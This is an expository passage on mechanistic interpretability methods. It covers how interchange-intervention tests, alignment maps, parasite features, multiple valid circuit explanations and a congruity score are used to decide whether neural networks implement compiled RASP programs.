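The reversal program shows how two encodings can pass the same test. Its variable `opp_index` holds, for each position, the position it should read from. Suppose two networks reverse strings of up to three letters. One stores `opp_index` as a one-hot vector, and its attention head gives position *j* a score equal to the vector's entry for *j*. The other stores it as a number *x*, and its head gives position *j* a score of 2*xj* − *j*², which is highest when *j* equals *x*. Both networks multiply the scores by a large constant, so the highest-scoring position gets practically all the attention.

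On "abc", position 0 should read from position 2 and return "c". On "xy", it should read from position 1. The test copies the value stored at position 0 from the run on "xy" into the run on "abc". In the program, this changes `opp_index` from 2 to 1, so position 0 should return "b".

| At position 0 | One-hot network | Numerical network |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value on "abc" | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Scores for positions 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 4 |
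| Output | c | c |
| Value copied from "xy" | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Scores after the swap | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Output after the swap | b | b |
| Map to `opp_index` | second entry + 2 × third entry | the number itself |

Both networks give the same answer as the program before and after the swap, so the difference in encoding is not evidence against either network running the program. Restricting the test to linear maps would not change the result, because both maps are already linear.

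The verdict depends on which interventions are allowed. Suppose the swap goes the other way and puts the value 2 into the run on "xy", which has no position 2. The program selects nothing and returns its default value, and a one-hot network with Tracr's marker would do the same. The numerical head gives the two letters scores of 0 and 3 and returns "y". The numerical network passes if the explanation covers only swaps to positions that exist in the string, and fails if the explanation covers all swaps. Researchers need to state the allowed swaps before they run the test.

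### Maps that can match anything

A sufficiently flexible map can make different algorithms look the same. Suppose one circuit compares *a*₁ with *a*₂, compares *a*₃ with *a*₄, and outputs whether the two results agree. A second circuit compares only *a*₁ with *a*₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies it to the output. Geiger and colleagues show that a one-to-one map turns the second circuit into the first, because the final answer and the comparison of *a*₁ with *a*₂ together determine whether *a*₃ equals *a*₄. Fixing the comparison of *a*₃ with *a*₄ at "equal" in the first circuit then corresponds to setting the final answer in the second to the result of comparing *a*₁ with *a*₂.

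Philosophers have long raised *triviality arguments* of this kind, according to which loose standards let a physical system implement far too many computations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version for neural networks. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- The activations in every layer still identify the input.
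- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network's neurons can be grouped to match the order of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of values that arise from real inputs. Roughly speaking, the map can identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, it can return activations that produce the required output. The map then does the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

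In experiments, even networks that could not solve the task got high scores. Sutter and colleagues used a small feed-forward network for checking whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal. With their most complex map, interchange-intervention accuracy exceeded 80% even when the network's weights were random. They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing "gave it to" with the right name in a sentence. With non-linear maps, an algorithm for this task perfectly matched models with random weights and the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task.

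The theorem doesn't apply if the maps are limited to linear ones, and the results are more plausible. In the largest of these models, the score with a linear map rose during training much as the model's accuracy did. But using only linear maps means assuming that networks store variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some variables are stored in other ways. They conclude that the choice of map has to depend on the case.

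Another safeguard is to test whether the map generalises. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about implementation are best explored alongside generalisation and prediction. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map scored poorly. Holding out some examples may not be enough, because the non-linear maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. For a sorting network, a harder test would use lists containing numbers that did not appear in the data used to fit the map.

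Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment in which a neuron is added to a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect any output. The test then swaps values along the diagonal between the neuron's direction and the direction that controls the verb's number. Replacing "man" with "woman" in this way also moves the activations along the number direction and can change "is" to "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the neuron.

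They call such a combination a *parasite feature* and found examples in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Agreement under interventions is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. In the thought experiment, swapping each direction separately would reveal the problem, because the added neuron has no effect and the number direction has the same value in both sentences, since both subjects are singular.

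### Several explanations of one network

Even without elaborate maps, many explanations can fit a small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It was small enough for them to enumerate the possible explanations in two ways:

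- They ran parts of the network on their own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.
- They started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent their variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

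As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations in networks trained on a single logic gate rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These tasks place unusually weak constraints on an explanation. Apart from random noise, XOR has only four inputs, so there are 16 ways to pair an input that supplies a value with an input that receives it. For lists of six numbers drawn from a set of five, there are about 244 million such pairs. Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. But larger networks also allow more alternative explanations. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten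 0s from 1s, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues say that several explanations of a network may be equally useful for predicting or controlling it. For finding out which algorithm the network runs, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough, since that would mean rejecting a different algorithm merely because it has one more node.

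In comparisons with compiled models, finding one program in a network does not rule out another. Huang and colleagues extracted a next-number program from their sorting network, which is evidence that the network runs that program. Strictly speaking, a separate test would be needed to show that it does not run the RASP sorter.

### Comparing networks without naming the program

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to compare two networks without first stating what either one computes. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their algorithm approximates this as follows:

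1. Make variants of each network by changing components that do not matter for its behaviour on the task. This should leave its program unchanged.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into those of its own variant, and back again. Do the same with the other network's activations.
3. Count a hit if the network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. Repeat the comparison starting from the other network.

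After *n* rounds, with two comparisons in each, the score is

```
congruity = 1 − |hits / n − 1|
```

If the networks run different programs, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant. For example, 180 hits in 100 rounds give a congruity of 0.2. If they run the same program, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, and 100 hits in 100 rounds give a congruity of 1.

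Sun and Toneva tested this on the task of deciding whether ten numbers include each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs. Four sort the numbers first, and the other two look for duplicates. They compiled each program with Tracr, then used the strict interchange-intervention training from *InterpBench* to produce 100 networks that follow it. These networks had 2 to 6 layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions, and all were at least 96% accurate. Networks that followed the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the group of sorting programs but only 0.01 between that group and the other two programs.

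Two programs can have a low score and still share variables. One of the duplicate-finding programs replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers, which is also the first step of the usual RASP sorter. If the four sorting programs use that sorter, they share this variable with the duplicate-finding program.

The method also gave plausible results for language models on the name-completion task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with particular GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain.

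They also prove bounds that connect activations to programs. Let *D* be the distance between the sets of networks that implement the two programs, and *R* the distance between the activations of the two networks under comparison. In simplified form:

```
D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + R + error terms
D ≥ (R − error terms) / (1 + c)
```

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much implementations of the same program can differ, and *c* limits how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the activations. The error terms account for differences in output and for information that the activations don't capture. If a program has very different implementations, κ is large, and similar activations are weak evidence that two networks run the same program.

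The linear comparison can also give a low score when two networks run the same program with different encodings, unless the variants include both encodings. In the reversal example, a linear map can turn the three one-hot codes into 0, 1 and 2, but no linear map can turn those numbers back into the codes, because it would place them along a straight line and the codes do not lie on one. The permutation test included only networks trained to follow a compiled program. Adding networks trained on the task alone would show whether ordinary training leads to any of the six.

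Comparing two networks' programs requires a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that without one, any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent. Both networks have the same trivial explanation, which is that they map each input to its answer. It is also always possible to build a third network that runs both side by side and averages their answers, and each of the original networks is an abstraction of this third one.

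### Three verdicts on a mismatch

Once researchers have fixed the program's variables, the allowed maps and the allowed interventions, a mismatch can receive one of three verdicts.

The network may run *the same program in another encoding*. To show this, researchers need a simple map under which swaps give the program's answers, even on inputs with symbols they did not use to fit the map. The same procedure should fail on a network with random weights, and the directions it finds should not be parasite features. The compressed sorting model, which appeared to store destinations as magnitudes, is a good candidate but still needs this swap test.

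Concluding that a network runs *another program* requires evidence against the original program as well as evidence for the new one. Either the original must fail a test that it passes on networks known to run it, or the network must be unable to run it. One-layer sorting networks can't run the RASP sorter, which needs two attention layers, but the evidence that they run bucket sort is mainly heatmaps. Both kinds of evidence are stronger for modular addition. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied was too small for the compiled one-hot table, and ablations supported the Fourier algorithm.

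The other program may use the same library of primitives or an enlarged one. RASP already has the averages and elementwise maps needed to build bucket sort, but next-number sorting needs graded attention scores. A new primitive needs support from other tasks, and rotation does not have that support yet.

A failed search for a short program is informative only if researchers report which primitives they allowed, how long the program could be, how closely it had to match the network, and whether the tables counted towards its length. The search should also succeed on similar networks that are known to run short programs. Huang and colleagues' failure on brackets nested three deep is weak evidence that no short program exists, because their method failed at the normalisation step, before the search for one began. The evidence would be stronger if methods with different requirements failed on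 the same network, but a search with a larger library of primitives could still find a short program.
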